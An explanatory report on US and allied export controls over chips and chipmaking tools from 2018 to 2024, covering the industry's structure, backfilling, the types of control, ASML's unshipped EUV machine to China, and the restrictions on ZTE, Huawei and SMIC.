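# How the United States and its allies coordinated export controls on chips and chipmaking tools, 2018 to 2024

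## Who makes chips and chipmaking tools, and how export controls work

Export controls are laws that forbid firms to send certain goods, software or technical knowledge abroad without an export licence from the government. Governments have long applied them to weapons and to "dual-use" goods, which have both civilian and military uses. Between 2018 and 2024 the United States, under Donald Trump and then Joe Biden, used export controls to keep advanced computer chips and the machines that make them out of China. It aimed to deny China the computing power for new artificial intelligence systems and modern weapons.

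American firms supply only part of what a chip factory needs. Much of the rest comes from the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea, Taiwan and Germany. *Understanding U.S. Allies’ Current Legal Authority*, a study by the Washington think tank CSIS, cites an estimate that the inputs to a typical chip may cross borders 70 times or more before the chip reaches a customer. The United States therefore had to persuade other governments or find a legal way to bind their companies, and it tried both in this period.

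### From design to packaging

Logic chips process data and memory chips store it. The two main types of memory are DRAM, a computer's working memory, and NAND, the flash memory that keeps its contents when the power goes off. The industry grades logic chips by "node", a label in nanometres (nm, billionths of a metre) that roughly tracks how small the transistors are. Smaller transistors let designers fit more computing into the same area for less electricity. Since October 2022, American rules have set the threshold for "advanced" production at 16/14 nm for logic, 18 nm for DRAM and 128 layers of cells for NAND.

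American firms dominate chip design, the first step in making a chip. According to *Taiwan at the Core* (2026), a statistical survey of the industry, they held about 69 percent of the world chip design market in 2024, against 17 percent for Taiwanese firms and 12 percent for Chinese ones. Designers depend on specialised software, and about 70 percent of that market belongs to Cadence and Synopsys, both American, and an American subsidiary of Germany's Siemens. The exception to American dominance is memory, where South Korea, the home of Samsung and SK Hynix, accounted for 60 percent of the value added in design in 2022. Those two companies and the American firm Micron also make most of the world's high-bandwidth memory, the stacked memory that AI chips need.

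Many of the largest chip designers, including Nvidia, own no factories. They send their designs to a contract manufacturer, or foundry. TSMC of Taiwan took 64 percent of world foundry revenue in 2024 and 72 percent in the first quarter of 2026. Samsung is a distant second, and SMIC, China's leading chipmaker, is third with 5 to 6 percent.

A chip factory, or "fab", builds chips in layers, repeating a series of steps for each layer. One machine lays a thin film on a disc of silicon, another coats the film with a light-sensitive chemical called photoresist, a third prints a pattern on it with light, and a fourth cuts away whatever the pattern leaves exposed. Other machines check the result. Making a single chip takes over a hundred different pieces of equipment.

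The printing step is called lithography, and ASML of the Netherlands has about 83 percent of the market for lithography machines. Its competitors, Canon and Nikon of Japan, sell mainly to makers of older chips. Only ASML makes the most advanced machines, which use extreme ultraviolet light (EUV) and cost hundreds of millions of dollars each. The previous generation, immersion DUV, uses deep ultraviolet light and prints through a thin layer of water. ASML depends on Carl Zeiss SMT in Germany, its only supplier of lenses and mirrors, and has told investors that without Zeiss it would "effectively cease to be able to conduct our business". Four Japanese companies supply roughly three-quarters of the high-end photoresist.

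Applied Materials and Lam Research of the United States and Tokyo Electron of Japan make most of the tools for deposition (laying down films) and etching (cutting them away), and they compete in both. KLA, another American company, is the specialist in inspection and measurement tools, though Applied Materials and Tokyo Electron compete with it in some products.

Packaging is the last step, when a plant cuts the finished disc into chips, encloses them and tests them. Among the ten largest packaging contractors, Taiwanese firms made 54 percent of sales in 2024, Chinese firms 28.5 percent and the American firm Amkor 15 percent.

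China's weak point in chipmaking is equipment. It can build more fabs, but it still needs foreign machines to fill them. *Taiwan at the Core* reproduces Boston Consulting Group figures for 2022 in which China had 24 percent of the value added in wafer fabrication, more than any other country, but 3 percent in manufacturing equipment. The fabrication figure counts fabs by location, so it includes foreign-owned fabs in China.

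### Five companies and three governments

Five companies, here called the toolmakers, make most of those machines. The shares below are of the combined sales of the twenty largest equipment suppliers.

| Toolmaker | Home country | Main products | Share of top-20 sales, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASML | Netherlands | Lithography | 23.2% |
| Applied Materials | United States | Most steps except lithography | 20.3% |
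| Lam Research | United States | Etching, deposition, cleaning | 12.3% |
| Tokyo Electron | Japan | Coating, developing, etching, deposition, cleaning | 11.7% |
| KLA | United States | Inspection and measurement | 8.3% |

These add up to about 76 percent. The House Select Committee on the CCP, a US congressional committee that investigates the Chinese Communist Party and wants much tighter controls, estimates the five firms' share at 80 to 85 percent. It compared their combined 2024 revenue of $97.5 billion with world equipment sales of $117.1 billion. That revenue includes servicing as well as machines, so the estimate may be a little high. TechInsights' *Top IC Manufacturing Equipment Suppliers in 2025* lists the same five firms at the top of a market that had grown to $136 billion.

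American companies made about 43 percent of the top twenty equipment makers' sales, Japanese companies 27 percent, Dutch companies 26 percent and Chinese companies 3.5 percent. (The survey's own Japanese total is lower because it omits Advantest and Screen, two Japanese firms on its list.) The American, Japanese and Dutch governments could therefore cut off nearly all the foreign equipment a Chinese fab might want if they acted together, but one acting alone would be less effective.

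### Backfilling

Suppose a Chinese fab wants ten etching machines at $10 million each, and an American firm and a Japanese firm make equally good ones. Without export controls, the fab buys five from each. Now suppose the US government forbids the sale but the Japanese government does not.

The fab orders all ten from the Japanese firm. It may wait longer, pay more because it has lost its second bidder, and spend months adjusting its process to an unfamiliar machine, but it still gets ten machines. The ban therefore leaves Chinese production roughly unchanged, while $50 million of sales moves from the American firm to its Japanese competitor, which can spend some of the money on a better machine for next year. When a supplier in one country takes over sales that another country has forbidden its own firms to make, this is called backfilling.

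If Japan joins the ban, the fab gets neither machine and each supplier loses $50 million. The fab will then look for a third supplier, and a Chinese toolmaker whose machine was not good enough last year gains a customer. A joint ban therefore works best where the Chinese alternative is furthest behind.

The same calculation explains why allies hesitate. Japan profits most if the United States imposes controls and Japan does not. American companies therefore have good reason to demand that their government either drop the ban or impose it on their competitors too. Park (2026) argues in *Washington needs allies to make AI export controls work* that Washington has to acknowledge and offset these uneven costs if it wants allied cooperation to last. In December 2024, Gina Raimondo, Biden's commerce secretary, said she had to "make damn sure China can't just buy this stuff from Japan or Korea".

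Real machines are seldom perfect substitutes, so the calculation differs from case to case. EUV lithography machines have only one supplier, which is Dutch, so the Dutch government's refusal is enough to block sales. The example is more realistic for etching and deposition tools, which American and Japanese firms compete directly to sell.

There is some evidence of backfilling. The Select Committee obtained sales data from all five toolmakers and found that the Dutch and Japanese ones substantially increased their revenue from restricted Chinese companies as Washington tightened the rules on American firms. (It counts a company as restricted if it appears on any of three US government lists.) This is consistent with backfilling but doesn't prove that the foreign firms took the orders the American firms lost. Chinese purchases from the five toolmakers combined grew by 66 percent between 2022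 and 2024, so the foreign firms might have sold more anyway.

### Four kinds of control

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, writes and enforces export controls on dual-use goods. The State Department handles most weapons, and the Treasury handles financial sanctions. CSIS sorts the controls that matter for chips into four kinds, based on the item, the buyer, the intended use, or the people who help.

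A list-based control depends on the item being exported. BIS keeps a list that describes goods, software and technology in technical terms, and an exporter whose product fits a description may need a licence, depending on the destination. The description of a lithography machine, for example, includes a formula for the finest detail the machine can print. A control is country-wide if the licence requirement applies to every buyer in the destination country. The October 2022 rules on high-end AI chips were country-wide, so they covered sales to Chinese universities as well as to Chinese arms makers.

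An end-user control applies to named buyers. The main American instrument is the Entity List, a BIS list of foreign organisations to which nobody may ship US-controlled items without a licence. An American firm might need a licence to sell Huawei an ordinary component that it can sell freely to most other electronics companies in Shenzhen. The effect of a listing depends on its licensing policy. Under a "presumption of denial" BIS normally refuses licences, while under a looser policy a listed company may still buy many US-controlled items.

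An end-use control requires a licence for an item that could otherwise be exported without one, because of what the buyer will do with it. Until 2022 the United States reserved these controls for weapons of mass destruction (nuclear, chemical and biological arms and the missiles that carry them). In October 2022 BIS extended them to the production of advanced chips in China. An unlisted cleaning machine then needed a licence if it was going to a Chinese fab making 7 nm processors, but not if it was going to one making 40 nm chips for washing machines.

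The fourth kind, known as the US persons rule, covers services. It forbids American citizens and companies to support a listed activity without a licence, even when no American goods are involved. For example, an American engineer needs a licence to repair a Japanese machine in an advanced Chinese fab. This rule, too, had applied to weapons of mass destruction, and BIS extended it in October 2022, reasoning that help with advanced chips could amount to support for such weapons.

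Each kind of control can be evaded. Engineers can design a product to fall just short of a listed threshold, as Nvidia and other American designers did after October 2022 with chips that BIS later judged to offer "nearly comparable AI model training capability". A new company can take the place of a blacklisted buyer. The Select Committee suspects that some of Lam Research's sales shifted between 2023 and 2024 from restricted Chinese firms to newer ones that the United States had not yet listed.

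End-use controls have a different weakness. They rely on the seller knowing what happens inside the fab, and much equipment is "node-agnostic", meaning it can make both advanced and older chips. ASML's older immersion DUV machines suit 28 nm production, which the rules allow, but can also help a fab reach 7 nm, which the rules are meant to prevent. The Select Committee concludes that country-wide controls work best because they make diversion difficult. They also block the most legitimate sales, which is a large part of why governments have used them sparingly.

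### How American law reaches foreign-made goods

When a Dutch company builds a machine in the Netherlands and ships it to Shanghai, the US government sometimes claims authority over the sale, even though the machine never enters the United States. It does so in two ways.

Under the de minimis rule, a foreign product needs an American licence if American parts that would themselves need a licence make up more than a set share of its value, normally 25 percent for China. For example, the rule requires a licence to send a $10 million Japanese machine to China if it contains $3 million of such parts, but not if it contains $2 million. Manufacturers can try to avoid the requirement by finding non-American parts.

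Under the foreign direct product rule, the United States claims control over goods made abroad with American technology or software, or with equipment derived from either. A chip from a TSMC plant in Taiwan can therefore need an American licence without containing any American parts, because American machines helped to make it. This rule is far harder to escape, since a manufacturer would have to refit its factory, and American firms are strong in almost every category of tool. The rule has several versions, each for particular buyers or goods, and Washington has repeatedly widened its use since 2020. No ally has a meaningful equivalent.

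The legal authority for these controls comes from the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. For years before it, the export control system had no permanent statute of its own. Presidents kept the regulations in force under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, a 1977 law that lets them restrict commerce after declaring a national emergency. The 2018 Act provided permanent authority to control exports from the United States, re-exports from one foreign country to another, and transfers within a foreign country. It also added an emphasis on emerging technologies. Edward Royce, who chaired the House Committee on Foreign Affairs, told colleagues that it closed gaps through which China might obtain artificial intelligence and advanced semiconductors. CSIS says it is more accurate to describe the Act as codifying what the government was already doing. On either reading, later administrations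 could impose new chip controls through BIS regulations without asking Congress for a new law each time.

### CoCom and the Wassenaar Arrangement

The allies' system for coordinating export controls was older and designed for other purposes. From 1949, the United States and its partners used the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls (CoCom) to coordinate controls against the Soviet bloc. The members had a clear adversary and a common list of goods to keep from it. That adversary was gone when the Cold War ended, and in November 1993 the 17 members agreed to dissolve CoCom, which ceased to exist on 31 March 1994.

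CoCom's members kept using its lists as national controls while they negotiated a successor. In September 1995 they admitted Russia, Poland, Hungary, the Czech Republic and Slovakia to the talks, all from the former Soviet bloc that CoCom had been set up to contain. The talks produced the Wassenaar Arrangement, named after the suburb of The Hague where the negotiators met. It began work in 1996 with 33 members and now has 42, including the United States, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. China and Taiwan are not members.

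The Wassenaar Arrangement keeps a common list of dual-use goods, and each member undertakes to control the items on it. It is poorly suited to a campaign aimed at one country's chip industry. Its founding text of 1996 provides that it "will not be directed against any state or group of states". According to the Arrangement's own account, all decisions need consensus, the decision-making body normally meets once a year, and each government decides for itself whether to grant or refuse a particular licence. A listing therefore obliges the Netherlands to require a licence for a machine, but not to refuse one.

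It is also slow. CSIS estimates that adding an item can take up to three years even in favourable conditions. Russia can block any proposal, and CSIS considers agreement on anything with geopolitical implications unfeasible while Russia remains a member. A January 2024 European Commission white paper also cited reports that Russia had blocked controls on emerging technologies. Members keep their deliberations confidential, so outsiders have trouble checking who blocked what.

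Wassenaar members can still reach consensus on changes to the control list, evidently when the goods are not in dispute. According to the Wassenaar Arrangement's *Statement Issued by the Plenary Chair on 2025 Outcomes* (2025), members meeting in Vienna that December revised the entries for lasers, imaging sensors, seabed surveying equipment and parachutes, and removed some underwater lights from the list. The statement does not mention chipmaking tools.

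This matters more to the allies than to the United States, because their export control laws were built around the international lists. Most of them can add items on their own, but they lack several other powers that the United States has. Some like-minded members have responded by agreeing on controls among themselves and then enacting them nationally, an informal practice known as "Wassenaar minus one".

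The European Union has since built a version of this into its own law. The Commission may add an item to the EU's common control list only to match a commitment that the member states have accepted, which used to mean waiting for Wassenaar or a similar body. In May 2025, the member states confirmed a first set of commitments outside those bodies, according to National Law Review's *EU export control list update* (2026). The Commission used them to create EU-only entries, including one for chips with very high computing performance. A second set took effect on 20 November 2026. It covers a wider range of data-centre chips, certain deposition and cleaning tools, and equipment for inspecting the masks that carry the patterns for EUV lithography. The United States had introduced its own China-wide controls on advanced chips and chipmaking tools four years earlier.

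## The Dutch EUV machine that was never shipped to China, 2018 to 2020

In April 2018 the Chinese foundry SMIC ordered an EUV lithography machine from ASML. Nikkei Asian Review's *ASML chip tool delivery to China delayed amid US ire* (2019) put the cost at about €150 million including service contracts, more than SMIC's profit for 2018. ASML was due to deliver the machine at the end of 2019 and finish installing it by mid-2020. ASML did not name the customer, but Nikkei and the Dutch broadcaster NOS both identified it as SMIC, and SMIC said the project was at the "paperwork stage".

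ASML needed an export licence from the Dutch government to ship the machine. It got one in 2018, and the United States spent the following year trying to stop the sale.

### The American campaign

Most of the public evidence comes from Reuters' *Trump administration pressed Dutch hard to cancel China chip-equipment sale*, a January 2020 investigation that relies largely on unnamed sources. American officials first examined whether they could block the sale outright. They also held at least four rounds of talks with Dutch officials. US Defense Department staff met their Dutch counterparts several times to discuss the security risks, and Reuters' sources described meetings at the Dutch embassy in Washington in late 2018 and January 2019.

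In June 2019 Mike Pompeo, Trump's secretary of state, visited the Netherlands and urged the prime minister, Mark Rutte, to block the sale. In public Pompeo did not mention chip equipment and asked only that allies not "endanger our shared security interest". When Rutte visited the White House on 18 July, Charles Kupperman, the deputy national security adviser, raised the sale with Dutch officials, and the Americans gave Rutte a classified intelligence report on what might happen if China acquired ASML's technology. Reuters could not determine whether Trump himself mentioned the machine.

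By then ASML's licence had expired, unused, on 30 June. Dutch authorities normally decide on an application within eight weeks, and the government's public database showed no new licence in the eight weeks after the expiry. According to Reuters, the government decided against renewal shortly after the White House visit. ASML said in November 2019 that the government was still processing its request for a renewal or extension, and in January 2020 it was still waiting. Van Gerven reported in *US report recommends sinking more ASML exports to China* that the request was still under review in March 2021, with no date for a decision. By then the industry generally assumed the licence was on hold indefinitely.

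### Expired, not cancelled

Later accounts often describe these events loosely. Fortune's *US widens chip controls, leans on Netherlands to stop fixing chipmaking machines* (2024) credits "U.S. rules imposed in 2019" with stopping EUV sales to China. *Litho World & Commerce* (2023), an explainer by Graphien, a pseudonymous chip industry veteran, calls the episode a Dutch ban. The National Security Commission on AI, an expert body that advised the US government, wrote in its *Blueprint for Action* (2021) that the contract had expired. Other accounts refer to a cancelled licence.

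The evidence indicates that the licence expired and the Dutch government did not issue another. Nobody revoked it, neither government published a new rule, and the Dutch did not announce a refusal. Of the short descriptions, CSIS's *Clues to the U.S.-Dutch-Japanese Semiconductor Export Controls Deal* comes closest, saying that the Dutch stopped granting licences for EUV machines to China in 2019.

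The White House meeting could have influenced only the renewal of the licence, which had expired 18 days before Rutte received the intelligence report. Reuters says only that the pressure "appears to have worked". Delivery was planned for the end of 2019, six months after the licence expired, so ASML would have needed a renewal even if nobody in Washington had objected. The Dutch government could therefore stop the shipment without revoking a licence.

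ASML denied that it was giving in to American pressure. "ASML just follows the law," a spokeswoman said in the South China Morning Post's *Dutch chip maker ASML denies reports*. But one of Nikkei's sources said ASML had held the machine back to avoid upsetting the Americans. Both accounts could be true, but ASML could not have shipped the machine without the missing licence, even if it had wanted to.

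Leaving the application undecided probably suited the Dutch government. The business daily Het Financieele Dagblad described it as under pressure from both Washington and Beijing, with large economic interests at stake on each side. Nearly every party in parliament agreed that the Netherlands should decide for itself who gets a licence. An open refusal would have given China something to protest about and given Dutch politicians a reason to ask who had made the decision.

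### Why Washington had to persuade

ASML builds its EUV machines in the Netherlands, so the US government examined whether their American parts gave it jurisdiction over sales to China. Under the de minimis rule, those parts had to make up more than 25 percent of a machine's value, or $37.5 million for a $150 million machine. The Commerce Department audited ASML's EUV machine, and one person told Reuters that the American share fell below the threshold.

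The audited figure is not public. A source told Nikkei that ASML made about a fifth of the components for its machines at a plant in Connecticut. If those parts also accounted for a fifth of the value, they would have been worth $30 million, which is $7.5 million below the threshold. This estimate is rough because other American suppliers would add to the total, while uncontrolled parts do not count towards it, as the Dutch trade minister, Sigrid Kaag, explained to parliament in *Vragen van de leden Weverling en Wiersma* (2020).

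In late 2019 the Commerce Department was considering a lower threshold for some cases. At 10 percent, for example, $15 million of controlled American parts would have been enough to require an American licence. Two Dutch members of parliament asked Kaag whether she found it acceptable for Washington to protect its strategic interests at the expense of Dutch companies. She declined to comment on unconfirmed reports but said the Netherlands had no plans for a comparable rule.

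### Why the Netherlands could refuse

EUV machines were on the Wassenaar Arrangement's control list, which EU law incorporates, so ASML could not ship one to China without a Dutch licence. Kaag described Dutch policy as assessing exports case by case before they leave the country. Rutte's government could leave the application undecided without a vote in parliament or the consent of other Wassenaar members.

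The list entry for lithography contained two tests, and a machine needed a licence if it met either one. The first was a light source with a wavelength shorter than 193 nm. The second was the ability to print features of 45 nm or less. Van Gerven, in *ASML forced to put Chinese EUV order on hold after US pressure*, reported both limits in January 2020, and the same limits appear in the EU list printed in the Official Journal of the European Union (2022). That text sets out how exporters must calculate the smallest feature:

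minimum feature size = wavelength × K ÷ numerical aperture

Light with a shorter wavelength prints finer patterns. The numerical aperture describes how wide a cone of light the lens can handle, and a larger one also gives finer patterns. K covers the rest of the printing process, such as how the fab lights the pattern and what photoresist it uses. K varies from fab to fab, but the entry fixes it at 0.35.

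| Machine | Wavelength | Numerical aperture | Calculation | Minimum feature size | Licence needed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EUV | 13.5 nm | 0.33 | 13.5 × 0.35 ÷ 0.33 | about 14 nm | Yes |
| Immersion DUV | 193 nm | 1.35 | 193 × 0.35 ÷ 1.35 | about 50 nm | No |

An EUV machine easily meets both tests. An immersion machine narrowly fails both. Its wavelength is exactly 193 nm, but the entry requires a shorter one, and its calculated feature size is 5 nm too large. ASML therefore needed no licence under this entry to keep selling immersion machines to China. Reuters reported that ASML expected its Chinese sales to grow in 2020 with or without the EUV licence.

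The 50 nm result came from the formula. According to Graphien, an immersion machine can actually print features of 38 nm, which corresponds to a K of 0.27. The entry would have covered immersion machines if it had set K at 0.31. Graphien objects that lithography engineers use the equation in reverse, starting with the feature size they have to print and calculating K from it.

The formula also ignores multiple patterning, as CSIS points out. A fab can build one layer of a chip in several printing or etching steps, producing much finer lines than the machine can print in a single exposure. SemiAnalysis' *The Gaps in the New China Lithography* gives the example of TSMC's "5 nm" chips. The finest metal lines in these chips repeat every 28 nm, so each line is about 14 nm wide. If the fab divides the printed pattern by four, the machine needs to print features no finer than 56 nm. An immersion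 machine can do that even according to the entry's pessimistic formula.

### What the refusal achieved

In 2019, according to Graphien, American officials believed that only EUV could produce 7 nm chips in volume, which gave them reason to think that blocking it would be enough. With an immersion machine, a fab had to print some critical layers of a 7 nm chip in three or four passes, each aligned with the earlier ones to within a few nanometres. This was slow and expensive, but it was publicly known to work, because TSMC had made its first 7 nm chips this way.

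SMIC later used it too. AEI's *The Lithography Loophole* (2026) cites estimates that SMIC's 5 nm process costs 40 to 50 percent more than TSMC's, and that as few as 20 percent of the chips work. Because SMIC and customers such as Huawei have accepted those costs, China can make small amounts of near-frontier chips without an EUV machine. Leaving one application undecided made advanced chips much more expensive for China, which is a substantial achievement, but it did not stop China from making them.

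As far as the public evidence shows, ASML has still never shipped an EUV machine to China. In June 2026 Bloomberg reported that Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary, had asked ASML whether one might have reached the country. ASML replied that it had never shipped an EUV machine there, nor any component specially designed for one. According to Tom's Hardware's *ASML denies it has ever shipped an EUV scanner to China*, an internal ASML presentation listed 314 EUV systems in operation and 26 retired, none of them in China. US officials said they had information that ASML had exported related equipment, including systems for transporting EUV machines, but declined to show it. In July the Dutch trade minister told parliament that the authorities had no grounds for enforcement action at that time (Sjoerdsma, 2026, *Beantwoording vragen van het lid Hoogeveen*).

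This was an unusually easy case, however. No other company could supply the machine, and the legal power to block the sale already existed. The cost was also small, since the machine's price of about €150 million was under 2 percent of ASML's annual system sales of €8.3 billion. China accounted for 19 percent of those sales, or roughly €1.6 billion, so a wider ban would have been a much bigger request.

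The quiet approach had drawbacks. The Dutch government had made no public commitment, so a later cabinet could have approved the next application without changing any rule. The Americans had also asked a Dutch company to give up a sale while their own toolmakers kept selling to China, which still caused resentment five years later. In a 2024 question to the government, a member of the Tweede Kamer, the lower house of the Dutch parliament, argued that Chinese firms could make advanced chips only by combining ASML's older machines with very advanced American etching technology, which the US government had continued to let American firms export.

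### The 2021 recommendation

In March 2021, the National Security Commission on AI recommended that the United States, the Netherlands and Japan close the gap by adopting a presumption of denial for sales to China of both EUV and immersion DUV machines. It reasoned that the better immersion machines could make chips at 16 nm and below, the range it considered most useful for advanced AI. The policy would also cover specialised EUV components, including light sources and mirrors. The Commission expected denial to hurt existing Chinese factories too, by making repairs harder.

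Japan had to be part of the plan because Nikon also makes immersion machines and could have filled the orders if only the Netherlands had refused them. The Commission drafted an executive order directing the secretary of state to convene the Dutch and Japanese governments within 180 days. The secretary would then report to the president on whether the allies were selling such equipment to China, what legal changes each would need to make to stop, and whether they were willing to make them. To partly offset the loss of Chinese sales, the Commission suggested subsidising new chip factories in the United States, which would need machines from the same suppliers.

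The recommendation was harder to carry out than it sounded, because officials can deny a licence only if the seller needs one, and the Wassenaar entry did not require one for an immersion machine. The Netherlands would first have to create that requirement, either by winning consensus at Wassenaar or by acting outside it. The Commission noted that many allies lacked the legal authority to impose their own controls, and urged Washington to press them to pass the necessary laws. The Dutch government introduced its own licence requirement for advanced immersion machines in 2023.

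## Huawei and SMIC: American law applied to chips made in Asia, 2018 to 2020

While American officials lobbied the Dutch over one machine, the Commerce Department was learning how much it could do to Chinese electronics companies on its own. It began with ZTE, China's second-largest telecoms equipment maker after Huawei.

In March 2017 ZTE accepted penalties of $1.19 billion for illegally shipping equipment to Iran and North Korea and misleading investigators. It also accepted a seven-year ban on dealing in American goods, which BIS suspended on condition that ZTE comply with the settlement. According to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Secretary Ross Announces Activation of ZTE Denial Order* (2018), ZTE then claimed to have disciplined the employees responsible, when it had paid them full bonuses. BIS activated the ban on 15 April 2018.

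The ban was a "denial order", which is harsher than an Entity listing. The order barred ZTE from any transaction involving US-controlled items and barred everyone else from joining it in one. The company relied on Qualcomm and Micron for chips, Lumentum and Acacia for optical parts, and Google for its phones' operating system. On 10 May, less than four weeks after the ban, ZTE said it had suspended all major operations.

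Three days later, Trump tweeted that he and Xi Jinping were working to get ZTE back into business. "Too many jobs in China lost," he wrote, as Fortune's *Trump Says He’s Working With Xi Jinping* (2018) reported. The Commerce Department had called the order unrelated to trade policy, but the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. lifts ban on ZTE after the Chinese firm pays $1.4-billion penalty* (2018) described lifting it as a key Chinese demand in the trade dispute. BIS lifted the order on 13 July. In return, ZTE paid $1 billion, put another $400 million in escrow, replaced its board and accepted American-appointed compliance monitors for ten years, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Commerce Department Lifts Ban After ZTE Deposits Final Tranche* (2018).

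The United States could evidently halt a large Chinese company's operations in a month using only its control over American parts. But Trump's willingness to trade the ban away made it harder to persuade other governments that such measures were purely about security or law enforcement.

### The 2019 Huawei listing

Huawei was a much bigger target, as the world's second-largest smartphone maker and a leading supplier of 5G networks. On 16 May 2019, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) added Huawei and 68 affiliates, including its chip designer HiSilicon, to the Entity List, with a presumption of denial for export licence applications. BIS's *Addition of Entities to the Entity List* (2019) cites a 13-count US indictment that included charges of violating sanctions on Iran. BIS added 46 more affiliates in August, reasoning that Huawei would otherwise use them to get around the listing.

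Google and other suppliers cut ties with Huawei, but TSMC, which made HiSilicon's Kirin phone processors, did not. A week after the listing, a TSMC spokeswoman said the company expected no major change in shipments. She told the Taipei Times (2019) that American software and technology made up less than 25 percent of TSMC's products, according to an internal assessment and an outside American lawyer.

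The same de minimis threshold that had kept ASML's EUV machine out of American jurisdiction also kept the Entity listing from covering a Kirin chip made in Taiwan. The foreign direct product rule of the time did not cover the chip either, because it applied only to goods controlled for national security reasons and to certain military and space items, and an ordinary phone processor was none of these.

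So for a year, American companies needed licences to sell to Huawei, while its most important foreign supplier did not. BIS also softened the listing with a temporary general licence, which let companies keep supporting existing Huawei networks and phones. Some of those networks were in the United States, and the Rural Wireless Association told BIS that as many as a quarter of the country's rural carriers had Huawei equipment.

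### The rule of May 2020

BIS responded with a new version of the foreign direct product rule for Huawei and its listed affiliates, effective 15 May 2020. A foreign-made item now needed a licence if the seller knew it was destined for Huawei and it met either of two tests (Federal Register, 2020).

Under the first test, a chip design fell under US jurisdiction if HiSilicon used specified American technology or software to create it. The rule gives electronic design automation software as an example, and American firms dominate that market.

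Under the second test, a chip needed a licence if Huawei had designed it and if the plant that made it, or a "major component" of that plant, was a direct product of specified American technology or software. A major component meant any equipment essential to production, including testing equipment. BIS later explained that this included specified equipment at every stage from product engineering to quality assurance, wherever it was built.

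The rule listed this technology and software under 16 codes on the US control list, in the categories for electronics, computers, and telecoms and information security. Half of the codes cover items that exporters can normally send to most countries without a licence, so the rule was much broader than a ban on using America's most sensitive technology to help Huawei.

The rule also set no minimum share of American technology. Suppose 99 of a Taiwanese fab's 100 machines contain no American technology, but the fab checks Huawei's chips with the last, an American inspection tool. Those chips need a licence. One company complained to BIS that the agency ignored small American inputs elsewhere in its rules, but BIS did not add a threshold here.

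In practice, no fab came close to this limit. The market research firm Counterpoint Research estimated that Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA alone had more than 40 percent of the equipment market in 2019, and that American companies supplied most of TSMC's equipment.

### The August extension

The May rule still let Huawei buy chips that other companies had designed. A Taiwanese company could design a standard phone processor, have TSMC make it on American machines and sell it to Huawei without a licence. The rule was also hard to apply to shared designs. Chip companies told BIS that several firms often contribute to one design, and that they could not always tell whether Huawei was one of them.

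BIS dealt with both on 17 August by dropping the requirement that Huawei had designed the chip. *Addition of Huawei Non-U.S. Affiliates to the Entity List* (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2020) extended the rule to any transaction in which Huawei was a party, including as buyer, middleman or end user. The rule also applied if the item would go into, or help make or develop, any part or equipment that Huawei produced, bought or ordered. A chipmaker could no longer avoid the rule by selling to a company that built camera modules for Huawei.

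BIS made the change partly for commercial reasons. It said that Huawei's purchases of uncontrolled foreign chips created an "uneven playing field" for suppliers that needed a licence to sell comparable products. BIS solved this backfilling problem by extending American law to those suppliers' foreign competitors.

A trade association asked BIS to exempt older technology, such as radio and signal-conversion chips made at 28 nm to 130 nm. BIS refused, saying the government needed to review every transaction. But it agreed to judge licence applications case by case if the foreign-made item could support only equipment below the 5G level, and kept the presumption of denial for everything else. BIS also let most of the temporary general licence expire, keeping only the part on cybersecurity research, and listed 38 more Huawei affiliates.

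The table shows how these changes applied to a Kirin processor and to a standard processor that Huawei might have bought instead. It assumes that TSMC makes both, with American machines but less than 25 percent American content.

| Period | Kirin processor designed by HiSilicon | Standard processor designed by a Taiwanese firm and sold to Huawei |
|---|---|---|
| Before 16 May 2019 | No licence | No licence |
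| 16 May 2019 to 14 May 2020 | No licence for the chip, though HiSilicon's American software suppliers need one | No licence |
| 15 May to 16 August 2020 | Licence needed, unless production began before 15 May and TSMC ships before the September deadline | No licence |
| From 17 August 2020 | Licence needed | Licence needed, unless production began before 17 August and the chip ships by the September deadline |

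The deadline in both cases was 14 September 2020. One company asked for two more months to allow for a realistic production cycle, and BIS refused.

### TSMC stops shipping

TSMC's chairman, Mark Liu, said in July 2020 that the company had taken no new Huawei orders since 15 May and had no plans to ship after 14 September, Caixin Global (2020) reported. TSMC's *2020 Annual Report* confirms that shipments stopped from 15 September. (Some TSMC-made chips did reach Huawei later through another customer, which TSMC cut off in October 2024, according to Fortune's *TSMC cuts off a customer that was secretly funneling chips to Huawei* (2024).)

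The American rule applied directly to companies shipping from abroad, so neither Taiwan nor South Korea had to change its law. The companies had strong reasons to obey. TSMC needed American machines, spare parts and software to serve all its other customers, and if it had ignored the rule, BIS could have issued a denial order like the one that stopped ZTE. Samsung was in the same position because its plants also used American tools. After August, the rule covered Samsung's standard memory chips as well as anything it might make to a Huawei design.

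Losing Huawei did little damage to TSMC, whose sales rose 25 percent in 2020 to a record NT$1.339 trillion. The Taipei Times (2021) reported that sales to TSMC's second-largest customer, which analysts took to be Huawei, rose 9.5 percent that year to NT$167 billion, even though shipments to Huawei stopped in mid-September.

The most likely explanation is stockpiling. If the customer was Huawei, TSMC's sales to it averaged about NT$12.7 billion a month in 2019 and NT$19.7 billion a month over the eight and a half months of 2020 when TSMC could still ship. The difference comes to about NT$59 billion, or four to five months of purchases at the 2019 rate. Some of this could reflect higher prices or ordinary growth. Huawei would also have had to order early, since after 15 May TSMC could ship only the chips it had already started making.

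A stockpile could only delay the loss of phone sales. In 2021 Huawei's chairman, Eric Xu, expected its smartphone revenue to fall by at least $30 billion to $40 billion that year, according to the Indian newspaper Deccan Herald. Part of that fall was due to Huawei losing its business with Google in 2019. But the company had kept selling phones on a large scale after that, so the 2020 chip rules probably caused much of the fall.

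### SMIC and "uniquely required"

After Huawei lost access to TSMC, SMIC was its obvious alternative. The foreign direct product rule also applied to SMIC, because its fabs used American machines too. But SMIC was under Chinese jurisdiction, so the United States could put pressure on it mainly by restricting what it could buy.

On 25 September 2020, BIS sent letters telling particular suppliers that they needed licences to sell to SMIC. On 18 December it put SMIC on the Entity List. An official said the government had "hard evidence" that SMIC's customers were using its chips to support the Chinese military.

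The United States treated SMIC much more gently than Huawei. The U.S. Department of Commerce applied the presumption of denial only to items "uniquely required" to make chips at 10 nm or below. BIS would decide other applications case by case. According to Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Adds 77 Entities to Entity List, Including China's SMIC* (2020), one official called this a "forward-looking technology redline" because SMIC was mostly making older chips and would "certainly" need an American tool to get to 10 nm.

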